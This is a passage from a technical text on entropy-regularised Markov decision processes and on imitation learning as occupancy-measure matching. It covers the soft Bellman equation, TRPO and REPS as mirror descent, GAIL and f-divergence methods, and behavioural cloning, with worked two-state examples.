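∂H_π/∂d(s,a) = −log π(a|s).

(Differentiating the logarithms also produces a −1 and a +1, which cancel.) This reward depends only on how the agent acts in s.

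The gradient of state entropy, −log d(s) − 1, depends on how often the agent visits s, and so on its behaviour in every state that can lead to s. In the example, if the agent acts uniformly at B, raising p from 0.5 to 1 increases d(B) from 0.25 to 0.4 and lowers the bonus term −log d(B) from 1.386 to 0.916, although the agent's behaviour at B does not change. The gradient of joint entropy, −log d(s,a) − 1, has the same problem.

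Policy entropy also has degree one, so multiplying d by a positive constant c multiplies H_π by c. Euler's theorem then gives ⟨∇H_π(d), d⟩ = H_π(d). An agent that receives −log π(a|s) at every step therefore has an expected return equal to its policy entropy. For state entropy, the same inner product is H_S(d) − 1. The −1 is the same for every policy, so it does not affect how policies compare. However, the gradient of state entropy depends on visit frequencies, which prevents a state-by-state recursion.

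### The soft Bellman equation

The policy-entropy problem is to maximise ⟨r,d⟩ + λH_π(d) over K, where the weight λ > 0 is called the temperature. Neu and colleagues showed, for long-run average reward, that a modified Bellman equation is the dual of this problem. Ying and Zhu (2020) give the steps for discounted reward in *A Note on Optimization Formulations of Markov Decision Processes*.

Attach a multiplier V(s) to the flow constraint of each state, write d(s,a) as d(s)π(a|s), and collect terms. The result is

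(1 − γ) Σ_s μ(s)V(s) + Σ_s d(s) { Σ_a π(a|s)[Q(s,a) − λ log π(a|s)] − V(s) },

with Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a)V(s'). Because policy entropy has degree one, d(s) comes out as a common factor, and each pair of braces contains the action probabilities of one state only. The maximisation over π therefore splits into a separate problem for each state.

Each of these problems is the conjugate of negative entropy. Its maximum is λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/λ), and the maximising policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ). The remaining unknowns are the weights d(s) ≥ 0. If the braces were positive in some state, increasing d(s) there would raise the expression without limit. The dual therefore minimises (1 − γ) Σ_s μ(s)V(s) subject to

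V(s) ≥ λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/λ) for every state s.

This is the dual linear programme for planning with the largest Q(s,a) replaced by a smooth approximation to it. If every state has a positive starting probability, the constraints hold with equality at the minimum, which gives the soft Bellman equation

V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/λ).

As λ shrinks to 0, the right side approaches max_a Q(s,a), and the ordinary Bellman equation returns. (In the average-reward version, the quantity to minimise is a single number, the regularised average reward, which every state's equation subtracts from r.)

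Some algorithms work directly with the expression before the maximisation, which contains both V and d. *Accelerating Primal-dual Methods for Regularized Markov Decision Processes* uses this form because the transition probabilities enter it linearly, whereas in the soft Bellman equation they appear inside exponentials.

 That 2022 paper is about making such algorithms converge faster.

For a worked case, take the two-state example with a reward of 1 for each step at B, γ = 0.5 and λ = 1. From either state, one action leads to A and the other to B, so

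V(A) = log(e^{V(A)/2} + e^{V(B)/2}) and V(B) = 1 + V(A).

Substituting the second equation into the first gives V(A) = 2 log(1 + e^{0.5}) = 1.948, so V(B) = 2.948. In both states, the agent takes the action leading to B with probability e^{0.5}/(1 + e^{0.5}) = 0.622. So it is at B with probability 0.622 at every step after the first, which gives d(B) = 0.311. The dual value, 0.5 × 1.948 = 0.974, equals the reward of 0.311 plus the policy entropy of 0.663.

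### What the entropy bonus costs

Without the bonus, the agent could have earned 0.5. In this example, the agent at temperature λ falls short of that by 0.5/(1 + e^{0.5/λ}), which is 0.189 at λ = 1, 0.0033 at λ = 0.1 and 0.00002 at λ = 0.05.

The standard guarantee is much weaker. It bounds the shortfall by λ times the divergence between an optimal policy and the uniform one. In the example this bound is λ log 2, or 0.035 at λ = 0.05. Müller and Cayci proved that the shortfall falls exponentially in 1/λ in every finite discounted problem where all states remain reachable, and they gave a lower bound that matches up to a polynomial factor. The exponent depends on the problem. In the example it is 0.5/λ, where 0.5 is the discounted reward the agent loses by taking the wrong action once. If several policies are optimal without the bonus, the regularised solution tends to the one with the highest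 policy entropy as λ goes to 0.

### TRPO, REPS and A3C

An alternative to lowering the temperature is to penalise distance from the previous policy instead of rewarding randomness. Mirror descent, a general method from convex optimisation, does this by repeating the update

d_{k+1} = argmax over d in K of [ ⟨r,d⟩ − (1/η) D(d‖d_k) ],

where D is a Bregman divergence and η is the learning rate. The penalty pulls towards a reference that itself keeps improving, so it does not hold the agent away from the optimum permanently. Neu and colleagues used this scheme to explain several algorithms that their inventors had derived in other ways.

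Relative entropy policy search (REPS; Peters et al., 2010) uses KL(d‖d_k), the divergence corresponding to joint entropy. Zimin and Neu noticed this connection in 2013, and it implies that REPS converges to the optimal policy when the environment is known. The REPS dual contains a single logarithm of a sum over all state-action pairs, so it has no Bellman-style recursion.

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), published by Schulman and colleagues in 2015, uses the divergence that belongs to policy entropy, with one shortcut. It weights states by how often the old policy visits them and ignores the effect of the new policy on those frequencies. This gives the update a closed form,

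π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) exp(η A_k(s,a)),

where the advantage A_k(s,a) is how much better action a is than the old policy's average choice in s. Strictly speaking, this makes TRPO an approximate form of mirror descent. Neu and colleagues recognised the update as MDP-E, an algorithm that Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour had analysed in 2009, and its known guarantees imply that TRPO converges to an optimal policy. Schulman and colleagues had claimed only that each policy is at least as good as the last, which leaves room for getting stuck. The stronger result applies to the exact version, with a known environment and no approximation by neural networks.

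In the two-state example, the action leading to B is always worth 0.5 more than the alternative. If we start from the uniform policy with η = 1, each update therefore multiplies the odds of that action by e^{0.5}. Its probability is 0.622 after one update, as in the soft solution at λ = 1, and 0.993 after ten, when d(B) is 0.497. After k updates, the policy is the soft-optimal policy at temperature 1/k. Müller and Cayci prove a continuous-time version of this correspondence for all finite discounted problems that satisfy their reachability condition.

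The analysis was less favourable to A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), the entropy-regularised policy gradient method of Mnih and colleagues (2016). A3C adds an entropy bonus at the states it currently visits but does not account for how changing the policy affects the entropy available later. The closed-form counterpart of its update is π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ exp(η A_k(s,a)), without the factor π_k(a|s).

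Neu and colleagues point out that this update's objective is not concave in either d or π and changes at every iteration, so the method may end at a poor local optimum or never settle. They write that they "believe" it does not converge, but they give no example of failure. The two-state environment is not an example either, because the closed-form update settles there after two rounds. They propose following the gradient of the true regularised objective instead, including the effect on later entropy.

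### The grid experiment

Neu and colleagues compared these methods on a small grid where an agent moves up, down, left or right, and each move succeeds with probability 0.9. Hitting a wall gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching one of three goals gives a reward of 5, 50 or 200, with larger rewards further from the start. The agent returns to a starting location after hitting a wall or reaching a goal. The difficulty is to discover the distant reward of 200 while still learning how the environment behaves.

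Each method had 20 runs for each value of η, and each run had 500 iterations of 500 samples. After every iteration, the algorithm re-estimated the transition probabilities and updated its policy.

With strong regularisation (small η), no method reached even the intermediate reward. With very weak regularisation, all of them settled on the intermediate reward early. In between, soft value iteration with a fixed temperature and a fixed uniform reference policy never found the best path, but all the other methods occasionally did.

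The experiment does not support the warning about A3C. It compared the suspect objective with the corrected version, raising η steadily during each run. The two performed very similarly, and generally slightly better than the mirror-descent methods, including TRPO. However, the experiment used one small environment with exact optimisation at each step, so it is weak evidence about A3C with neural networks.

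The paper also says that it offers no statistical reason to use entropy regularisation for exploring an unknown environment. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) later gave one. It showed that, for episodes of fixed length, the number of episodes needed to find a policy within ε of the best regularised value grows as 1/(λε), compared with 1/ε² for the unregularised problem. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of regularisation, because the advantage disappears when the goal is to get within ε of the best unregularised reward. Under the standard guarantee above, that goal requires λ to shrink in proportion to ε.

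Tiapkin and colleagues also study the entropy of an agent's whole trajectory. For a policy that depends only on the current state and time step, this equals the policy entropy summed over the episode plus the entropy of the environment's transitions. The transition entropy can be treated as an ordinary reward, so soft Bellman equations solve the problem. Their algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε episodes, compared with 1/ε² for their best algorithm for maximising the joint entropy of visits.

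### Other regularisers with a Bellman equation

Shannon entropy is not the only function that works. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, allow any strongly convex function Ω of the action probabilities in a state (one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere). In occupancy terms, the regulariser is

R(d) = Σ_s d(s) Ω(π(·|s)),

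which is convex in d and has degree one, so the derivation above goes through with Ω in place of negative entropy. The Bellman equation becomes V(s) = Ω∗(Q(s,·)), where Ω∗ is the conjugate of Ω.

The usual theory still holds. Each application of the right side of the equation multiplies the error by at most γ, so value iteration converges. The optimal policy is also unique. If Ω always lies between L and U, the loss in ordinary discounted return (not multiplied by 1 − γ) is at most (U − L)/(1 − γ).

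With Shannon entropy, every action keeps a positive probability, but the negative Tsallis entropy, Ω(π) = ½(Σ_a π(a|s)² − 1), can give bad actions a probability of exactly zero. In the two-state example, the action leading to B has probability 0.75 when the Tsallis term has weight λ = 1. At λ = 0.5 its probability reaches 1, so the agent behaves optimally, whereas Shannon entropy with the same weight gives 0.731.

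The theory covers the widely used soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic algorithms, which have a fixed entropy bonus, and TRPO-like methods, which penalise departures from the previous policy. With exact computation, the fixed-bonus algorithms converge geometrically, but to the solution of a modified problem. For the TRPO-like methods, Geist and colleagues show that the average shortfall from the original optimum over K iterations shrinks as 1/K. Their bounds on how errors accumulate under a fixed regulariser are the same as without regularisation, and they acknowledge that this does not explain why regularised algorithms do so well in practice. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) builds on the same regularised theory for agents that see only part of the state.

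### Mixing action and state entropy

State entropy does not fit this theory because it is not an average of some function of the action probabilities. *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization* (Grytskyy, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote, 2023) covers both action and state entropy by maximising ⟨r,d⟩ + αH_π(d) + βH_S(d) for long-run average behaviour, without discounting. The objective is concave for any non-negative α and β, and when α = β the two entropy terms sum to α times the joint entropy.

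When both weights are positive, the dual is to choose the values V, with no constraints, so as to minimise

β log Σ_s exp(x_s/β), with x_s = α log Σ_a exp(A_V(s,a)/α),

where A_V(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a)V(s') − V(s). If α = β, the two sums merge into one over all state-action pairs, as in REPS. As β shrinks to 0, the expression approaches the largest x_s, and minimising that is the dual problem behind the average-reward soft Bellman equation. For any β > 0, one sum ties all the states together. Grytskyy and colleagues solve it with an iterative method that converged in their tests.

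Policy entropy can also help with objectives that don't contain it. The previous section showed that for some concave utilities no fixed reward has the right optimal policies, because every fixed reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy. Adding policy entropy to the reward removes this obstacle almost entirely. If a policy π gives every action a positive probability, then with r(s,a) = log π(a|s) and λ = 1, V = 0 solves the soft Bellman equation, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1, and the soft-optimal policy is π. Policies of this kind can approximate every other policy arbitrarily closely.

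*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that, for any differentiable utility and any ε > 0, there is a reward for which a policy maximising that reward plus policy entropy has utility within ε of the best possible.

For state entropy in the two-state environment at γ = 0.9, one such reward is log 0.556 for the action leading to B and log 0.444 for the action leading to A. We can write this reward down only if we already know that p = q = 0.556 is optimal. Bagatella and colleagues therefore train a family of soft-optimal policies on a fixed dataset and search it when someone specifies a utility. Their theorem guarantees that an ideally trained family contains a good policy, but the search for it is approximate.

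## Imitation as matching visitation measures

Imitating a demonstrator can be a form of entropy-regularised reward maximisation. Let d_E be the expert's occupancy measure. Writing out the logarithm in the KL divergence gives

−KL(d‖d_E) = H_SA(d) + Σ d(s,a) log d_E(s,a).

The first term is joint entropy, and the second is the expected return under the reward log d_E(s,a). An agent that minimises this divergence therefore maximises a fixed reward plus joint entropy with weight 1. The reward favours state-action pairs the expert visits often, and the entropy keeps the agent from spending all its time on the most frequent ones.

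Maximising joint entropy is equivalent to imitating a uniform target. If the target u gives equal weight to all n state-action pairs, then −KL(d‖u) = H_SA(d) − log n, where log n is constant. The target need not be achievable. For example, in the two-state environment at γ = 0.5, a weight of 1/4 on every pair would break the flow constraints. The highest joint entropy any policy achieves there is 1.284, which leaves a divergence of log 4 − 1.284 = 0.102.

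Several targets can be combined in the same way. *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) describes the DemoDICE objective, −KL(d‖d_E) − αKL(d‖d_U), where d_U summarises a set of imperfect demonstrations. This equals 1 + α times the joint entropy of d, plus the expected value under d of the reward log d_E + α log d_U. The objective is concave in d but generally not in the policy.

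This divergence has a practical weakness, which is that it gives an infinite penalty for visiting a pair that the expert never visits. If the expert goes to B and stays there, every other policy has a utility of −∞, so a learner cannot tell a policy that is close to the expert's from one that is far from it. The most influential imitation algorithm of this kind uses a different divergence, which came from a result about inverse reinforcement learning.

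### From inverse reinforcement learning to matching

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a cost function (a negative reward) that explains an expert's behaviour. One can then train a policy on that cost. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon asked what policy the two steps together produce.

The inverse step chooses a cost c(s,a) that maximises

min over d in K of [ ⟨c,d⟩ − H_π(d) ] − ⟨c,d_E⟩ − ψ(c).

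A good c assigns low cost to the expert and high cost to every other policy, even after the others receive a bonus for policy entropy. The convex function ψ regularises the cost, because the search covers every function of state and action and could easily overfit a finite set of demonstrations. Given the chosen cost c̃, the reinforcement learning step finds the d̃ that minimises ⟨c̃,d⟩ − H_π(d).

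The theorem is that d̃ also minimises

ψ∗(d − d_E) − H_π(d),

where ψ∗ is the Fenchel conjugate of ψ. So the two steps are equivalent to maximising the concave utility F(d) = H_π(d) − ψ∗(d − d_E).

The proof uses a single function of both unknowns,

L(d,c) = ⟨c, d − d_E⟩ − ψ(c) − H_π(d).

For a fixed d, maximising L over c gives ψ∗(d − d_E) − H_π(d), by the definition of the conjugate. The matching problem is therefore min_d max_c L(d,c), while inverse reinforcement learning is max_c min_d L(d,c). Since L is convex in d and concave in c, and the polytope K is convex and bounded, the two problems have the same value by the minimax theorem. It follows that a solution d\* of the matching problem and the cost c̃ form a saddle point, so d\* minimises L(d,c̃) over d.

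By construction, d̃ also minimises L(d,c̃). Policy entropy is strictly concave on K, so L(d,c̃) has only one minimiser and d̃ = d\*. Without the entropy term, the learned cost could have many optimal policies, as the constant gradient reward does in the state-entropy example, and most of them could be nothing like the expert's.

The theorem assumes that a best cost exists. If ψ is constant and the expert is deterministic, no best cost exists and the costs grow without limit, because a policy that is optimal for a finite cost plus policy entropy gives every action some probability.

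### What the cost regulariser decides

The theorem turns the choice of ψ into a choice of how to measure the distance between the learner and the expert.

If ψ is constant, ψ∗(x) is infinite unless x = 0, so the learner must match the expert exactly. The costs then act as Lagrange multipliers on the constraints d(s,a) = d_E(s,a). Ho and Ermon interpret older inverse reinforcement learning algorithms as methods that adjust these multipliers and solve a full reinforcement learning problem after every adjustment. Exact matching is a poor goal when the expert's behaviour is known only from samples, because most state-action pairs in a large environment will be missing from the sample and the learner would have to avoid all of them.

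Another option is to allow only costs from some class C, by setting ψ to 0 inside C and to infinity outside it. The conjugate becomes

max over c in C of ⟨c, d − d_E⟩,

the largest amount by which the learner's cost exceeds the expert's. This is apprenticeship learning, which Abbeel and Ng introduced in 2004. They took costs of the form Σ w_i f_i(s,a), where the f_i are hand-chosen features and the weight vector w has length at most 1. The maximum is then the Euclidean distance between the learner's average features and the expert's. Syed and Schapire instead used weights that are non-negative and sum to 1, which gives the excess cost on the worst single feature.

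Apprenticeship learning scales to large problems, but it compares the learner with the expert only through the features. In the two-state environment with γ = 0.9 and one feature that indicates being at B, an expert with p = 1 and q = 0.111 spends half its time at B. So does the policy p = q = 0.556, and no cost in the class distinguishes the two policies. If the matching term has enough weight, the learner ends up at p = q = 0.556, because that policy has the highest policy entropy among those with d(B) = 0.5, even though it acts quite differently from the expert.

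The quadratic regulariser ψ(c) = ½‖c‖² gives ½‖d − d_E‖². This is half the squared distance in the table of members, which Zahavy and colleagues also classify as apprenticeship learning.

### The GAIL regulariser and its discriminator

GAIL's regulariser allows any cost that is negative everywhere and adapts to the demonstrations:

ψ(c) = Σ d_E(s,a) g(c(s,a)), with g(x) = −x − log(1 − e^x) for x < 0.

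Put this into the definition of the conjugate. The terms in d_E(s,a)c(s,a) cancel, and each pair contributes the maximum over c of d log(e^c) + d_E log(1 − e^c). Writing D for e^c, which lies between 0 and 1, gives

ψ∗(d − d_E) = max over D of Σ [ d(s,a) log D(s,a) + d_E(s,a) log(1 − D(s,a)) ].

This is the score of a classifier, the discriminator, that receives state-action pairs from the learner and the expert and outputs the probability D that a pair came from the learner. The best discriminator is D = d/(d + d_E). The algorithm gets its name from generative adversarial networks, which use the same score and are trained to produce images that a classifier can't distinguish from real ones.

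Substituting the best D gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence minus log 4. With m = (d + d_E)/2,

JS(d,d_E) = KL(d‖m) + KL(d_E‖m).

It is finite even when the two measures do not overlap at all, so it avoids the infinite penalties of KL(d‖d_E).

For a worked case, let γ = 0.5, with a uniform learner and an expert who goes to B and stays.

| Pair | Learner, d | Expert, d_E | D | −log D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
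| A, stay | 3/8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, switch | 3/8 | 1/2 | 0.429 | 0.847 |
| B, stay | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 1.609 |
| B, switch | 1/8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The divergence is 0.174 + 0.302 = 0.476, out of a possible 2 log 2 = 1.386. (Most authors put a factor of one half in front of each KL term, which would make it 0.238. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) does so, and therefore writes the discriminator's best score as −log 4 + 2JS. Ho and Ermon also leave out the factor 1 − γ in their occupancy measures, which would double the figure here.)

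The last column of the table gives the gradient reward, −log D(s,a), which is the exact derivative of −JS with respect to d(s,a). A learner that improves its return under this reward therefore moves in a direction that increases the concave utility. Going to B and staying there has the highest return, 1.228, so in this case maximising the first reward already recovers the expert's behaviour. The practical algorithm trains a neural network discriminator on sampled pairs, without computing d, and alternates the discriminator's updates with TRPO steps on the policy. This scheme can also be interpreted as a game.

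*f-IRL* (2020) points out that once the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. This raises the separate question of whether the learned cost is of any use as a reward.

### The GAIL experiments

Ho and Ermon tested the algorithm in 2016 on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid body run. They trained the experts with TRPO on the true cost. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. They varied the number of demonstrations from 1 to 10 on the three classic tasks, from 4 to 25 on most of the others and from 80 to 240 on the humanoid.

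The three baselines were behavioural cloning, which fits the expert's actions by supervised learning without interacting with the environment, and the two apprenticeship methods described above, feature matching and its worst-feature variant. All methods used the same policy network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, and the three that interacted with the environment had the same amount of interaction.

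Average scores on the humanoid were as follows. The expert scored 9,575 and a random policy 123.

| Demonstrations | Cloning | Feature matching | Worst feature | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |
| 160 | 3,655 | 5,121 | 5,412 | 10,120 |
| 240 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 5,145 | 10,362 |

More data helped cloning a great deal but feature matching hardly at all, which fits the theory, since the features limited how well feature matching could do. On a four-legged "ant", both apprenticeship methods did worse than random. The differences on the classic tasks were small. In the detailed results, feature matching is slightly ahead of GAIL on mountain car with some of the datasets, although the paper states that GAIL always beat the baselines on the classic tasks.

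By contrast, cloning outperformed GAIL on Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm touches a target. With 4 demonstrations, cloning scored −11.0 and GAIL −67.2, worse than the random policy's −43.2. A policy-entropy weight of λ = 0.001 improved GAIL's score to −32.4. With 18 demonstrations, cloning scored −4.8 and GAIL between −8.3 and −5.0 depending on λ, close to the expert's −4.1.

On the other eight tasks, λ was zero. The experiments therefore support matching by Jensen–Shannon divergence but provide little evidence about the entropy term on which the theorem depends. One reason to omit this term when the expert is deterministic is that any λ > 0 moves the optimum away from the expert's behaviour, because the gradient reward for policy entropy, −log π(a|s), is unbounded for actions the learner never takes.

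GAIL needed fewer demonstrations but more interaction with the environment. The humanoid runs used 1,500 iterations of 50,000 state-action pairs each, or 75 million in total, which is comparable to what TRPO needs to learn from the true cost function.

### Other divergences

The Jensen–Shannon and KL divergences belong to a family called f-divergences,

D_f(d_E‖d) = Σ d(s,a) f( d_E(s,a)/d(s,a) ),

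where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Every f-divergence is convex in d, so minimising any of them is a concave utility problem. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, fitted the family into the theorem above. If ψ(c) = Σ d_E(s,a)[f∗(c(s,a)) − c(s,a)], the terms in d_E c cancel as they did for GAIL, and ψ∗(d − d_E) is the f-divergence of d from d_E.

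If the learner can reproduce d_E exactly, most choices of f give the same solution, because the divergence is zero at d_E and positive everywhere else. The choice of f matters when exact matching is impossible, and it also affects the path that learning takes. In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) consider experts who do the same task in several ways. They argue that GAIL and cloning often produce an average of these ways, which may match none of them, and that minimising KL(d‖d_E) is better because the learner can settle on one.

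Each divergence leads to a reward that depends on ℓ = log(d_E/d), the log-ratio of the expert's visits to the learner's.

| Divergence | Algorithm | Reward used | Gradient of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(d‖d_E) | AIRL (2018) | ℓ | ℓ − 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | GAIL (2016) | log(1 + e^ℓ) | log(1 + e^ℓ) |
| KL(d_E‖d) | FAIRL (2019) | −ℓe^ℓ | e^ℓ |

(Accounts of GAIL's reward conflict. Ghasemipour and colleagues write that it only discourages the learner from visiting a pair more than the expert does, and later authors describe the reverse. The 2019 description fits −log(1 + e^(−ℓ)), a common variant. The original cost, log D, gives the reward in the table.)

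AIRL's reward differs from the gradient by a constant, which has no effect as long as episodes never end early. Ghasemipour and colleagues introduced FAIRL's reward because their general method could not handle KL(d_E‖d), and they proved that the reward's average under the learner's behaviour is proportional to −KL(d_E‖d). But the reward depends on d, and a policy update that treats it as fixed does not follow the gradient.

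In the example above, FAIRL's reward is −0.38 at (A, switch), −5.55 at (B, stay) and 0 at the two pairs the expert avoids, so a learner that maximises it will stay at A forever. The true gradient, e^ℓ, is 1.33 at (A, switch) and 4 at (B, stay), which sends the learner to B. FAIRL's reward increases with ℓ only below ℓ = −1, so it pulls the learner towards the expert only while the learner visits a pair more than about 2.7 times as often as the expert. Ghasemipour and colleagues describe the effect as covering the expert's distribution from the outside inwards. FAIRL worked well in their tests but poorly in later ones.

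The later tests come from Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, who had a language model search for a better reward. GPT-4.1-mini combined and modified reward functions written as code, starting from the known ones. The search trained a policy with each of 200 candidates on a small version of the game Space Invaders and kept those whose behaviour was closest to the expert's. The winner was

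r = ½ σ(ℓ)[tanh(ℓ) + 1], where σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)).

On that game it reduced the distance to the expert by 20% relative to GAIL and raised the normalised score by 12.5%. It also did best on two other small games. On five simulated robot tasks it had the highest mean, but its median was slightly lower than AIRL's. Chirra and colleagues attribute these results to the reward being bounded between 0 and 1 and close to zero for behaviour that looks random.

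They also write that the winning function corresponds to no valid f-divergence and so lacks theoretical guarantees, which seems too pessimistic. Any reward that increases with ℓ decreases as the learner visits the state-action pair more often, so it is the gradient of a concave function of d. Writing r(u) for the reward at u = d_E/d, the matching f is f(u) = u ∫₁^u r(v)/v² dv, whose second derivative is r′(u)/u. Both factors of the discovered reward are positive and increasing, so this f is convex and the reward does correspond to an f-divergence. The theory for exact matching in small problems therefore covers it, although that theory explains little about the behaviour of neural networks. FAIRL's reward does not always increase with ℓ, so its f is not convex.

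All f-divergences compare the two measures pair by pair and ignore how similar different states are. A robot that stops a centimetre from the target scores no better than one that stops a metre away. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys the alternative of measuring how far probability must move to turn d into d_E. The standard version, the Wasserstein distance, is a maximum of ⟨c, d − d_E⟩ over a class of costs, as in apprenticeship learning, but the class is much richer and contains every cost that never changes faster than the distance between pairs.

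### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning maximises the log-likelihood of the expert's actions, Σ d_E(s,a) log π(a|s). This is concave in the policy, because the logarithm is concave. To test whether it is a concave utility, write it in terms of d:

Σ d_E(s,a) [ log d(s,a) − log d(s) ].

The first logarithm is concave, but −log d(s) is convex. Holding d(s,a) fixed and varying d(s) therefore breaks concavity.

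In this example, γ = 0.9 and the expert always stays at A, so the log-likelihood is log π(stay|A). We compare two learners, both with d(A,stay) = 0.05.

- With p = 10/11 and q = 0, d(A) is 0.55 and the log-likelihood is log(0.05/0.55) = −2.398.
- With p = 0.655 and q = 1, d(A) is 0.145 and the log-likelihood is log(0.05/0.145) = −1.065.

The average of their occupancy measures has d(A) = 0.3475 and a log-likelihood of −1.939. If the log-likelihood were concave in d, it would be at least −1.731 there, the mean of the two values. Cloning is therefore outside the class, but it is still an easy problem because its log-likelihood is concave in the policy, whereas ordinary return is concave in d but not in the policy.

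What cloning leaves out can be stated exactly. The divergence KL(d_E‖d) splits into two parts,

KL(d_E‖d) = Σ_s d_E(s) log[d_E(s)/d(s)] + Σ_s d_E(s) KL(π_E(·|s)‖π(·|s)).

The second part is the cloning loss, up to a constant. The first compares how often the two visit each state. Adding it restores convexity in d. (Ke and colleagues list cloning as KL minimisation, which is correct for the KL divergence between whole trajectories. The transition probabilities cancel there, and only the action probabilities remain.)

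Because cloning ignores the state frequencies, a cloned policy that errs slightly may drift into states where it has no data and err more. If its action probabilities differ from the expert's by ε on average over the expert's states, the loss in ordinary discounted return can be of order ε/(1 − γ)². If instead the occupancy measures differ by ε in total, the loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), for rewards between −1 and 1.

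AIRL and cloning differ both in the direction of the KL divergence and in whether they match states, and Ghasemipour and colleagues tried to find out which difference matters in practice. On four simulated robots with 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations, FAIRL and AIRL did about equally well and cloning failed badly. With 4 demonstrations on the half-cheetah, FAIRL scored 7,924, AIRL 8,043 and cloning −62. They concluded that state matching is "conclusively" the main reason. This is plausible, and DAgger, which asks the expert what to do in states the learner reaches, also did well. But the comparison changes more than one thing at a time, because FAIRL interacts with the environment while cloning does not, and FAIRL's reward is not the gradient of KL(d_E‖d).

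Theory from 2025 and 2026 is more favourable to cloning. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) analyses an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and an adversarial reward together. The number of demonstrations it needs to get within ε of the expert grows as σ² log|R|/ε², where σ² is the variance of the expert's return and |R| is the number of candidate rewards. The best bound for cloning a stochastic expert replaces |R| with |Π|, the number of candidate policies. Under these bounds, interacting with the environment saves demonstrations only when there are fewer candidate rewards than policies. For deterministic experts, cloning needs only about 1/ε demonstrations.

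Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, obtain 1/ε for both demonstrations and episodes of interaction, even with random experts. Their method adds a KL penalty on the policy and a penalty on the square of the reward, averaged over a mixture of expert and learner visits. If the reward is otherwise unrestricted, maximising over it leaves a discrepancy proportional to

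Σ (d_E − d)² / (ωd_E + (1 − ω)d)

at each time step, where ω is the expert's share of the mixture. This is convex in d, so the problem stays in the class. The faster rate applies to the regularised objective with fixed penalties. As with the fast rates for policy entropy, it does not carry over to the unregularised gap, for which the rates in earlier work on adversarial imitation with general function classes are 1/ε². Zhou and colleagues themselves say that cloning's success rules out any general claim that interaction is necessary.

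### Matching part of the measure

Demonstrations do not always include actions. A video shows where someone's arm went but not the motor commands. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) matches the frequencies of transitions from s to s′ instead. These equal Σ_a P(s′|s,a)d(s,a), which is linear in d, so the objective remains concave. Several policies may share the same transition frequencies, for example when two actions have the same effect. Torabi and colleagues accept this because they want the learner to have the same effect on the world as the expert.

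They also drop the entropy term to simplify the analysis, and state that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning still reproduces the expert's transitions. This does not follow without strict concavity. If the expert makes every possible transition, the best GAIL cost is the constant −log 2, which every policy minimises. Their algorithm avoids the problem by minimising the divergence directly.

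One can also specify the target by hand. Ghasemipour and colleagues drew desired state distributions with a short script and trained a simulated arm to trace a sine curve without a reward function or demonstrations.

In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word fragment). *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) writes token-by-token imitation as an f-divergence between occupancy measures minus policy entropy, with GAIL as a special case. Its method, PARED, instead scores whole responses and matches the distribution of their features. Like apprenticeship learning, it cannot distinguish responses with the same features.

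### Several agents

With one agent, matching d_E guarantees the expert's return under every reward function, because return is a function of d. This guarantee is not enough for groups of agents with separate rewards. The usual standard is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. The Nash gap is the most any single agent could gain by such a change.

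*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that learners can match the joint occupancy measure of an equilibrium exactly and still have a Nash gap of order 1/(1 − γ), the largest order possible. This happens because the demonstrations don't show how the experts would act in states they never visit. For example, if two expert drivers always take turns at a junction, neither pushes in because of how the other would respond, so the demonstrations never include that response. A learner may instead give way whenever the other driver pushes in, which the other driver can exploit.

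Two sets of policies with the same d can therefore have different Nash gaps, because the recovery formula leaves actions in unvisited states arbitrary. This is harmless with a single agent. If the experts visit every state with positive probability, no actions are left arbitrary, and Bergerault and colleagues prove that exact matching then recovers the equilibrium.

Matching only the state frequencies can fail even when the experts visit every state. In one three-state game, the learners have the same state marginal as the experts but earn −1 per step instead of 2/3. The two players share one reward, so the failure isn't really strategic, and it can also happen to a single agent whenever rewards depend on actions.

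A further obstacle is that agents acting independently can only produce a non-convex set of joint occupancy measures. With one state and two players, they can produce "both choose left" or "both choose right", but an even mixture of the two requires coordination.

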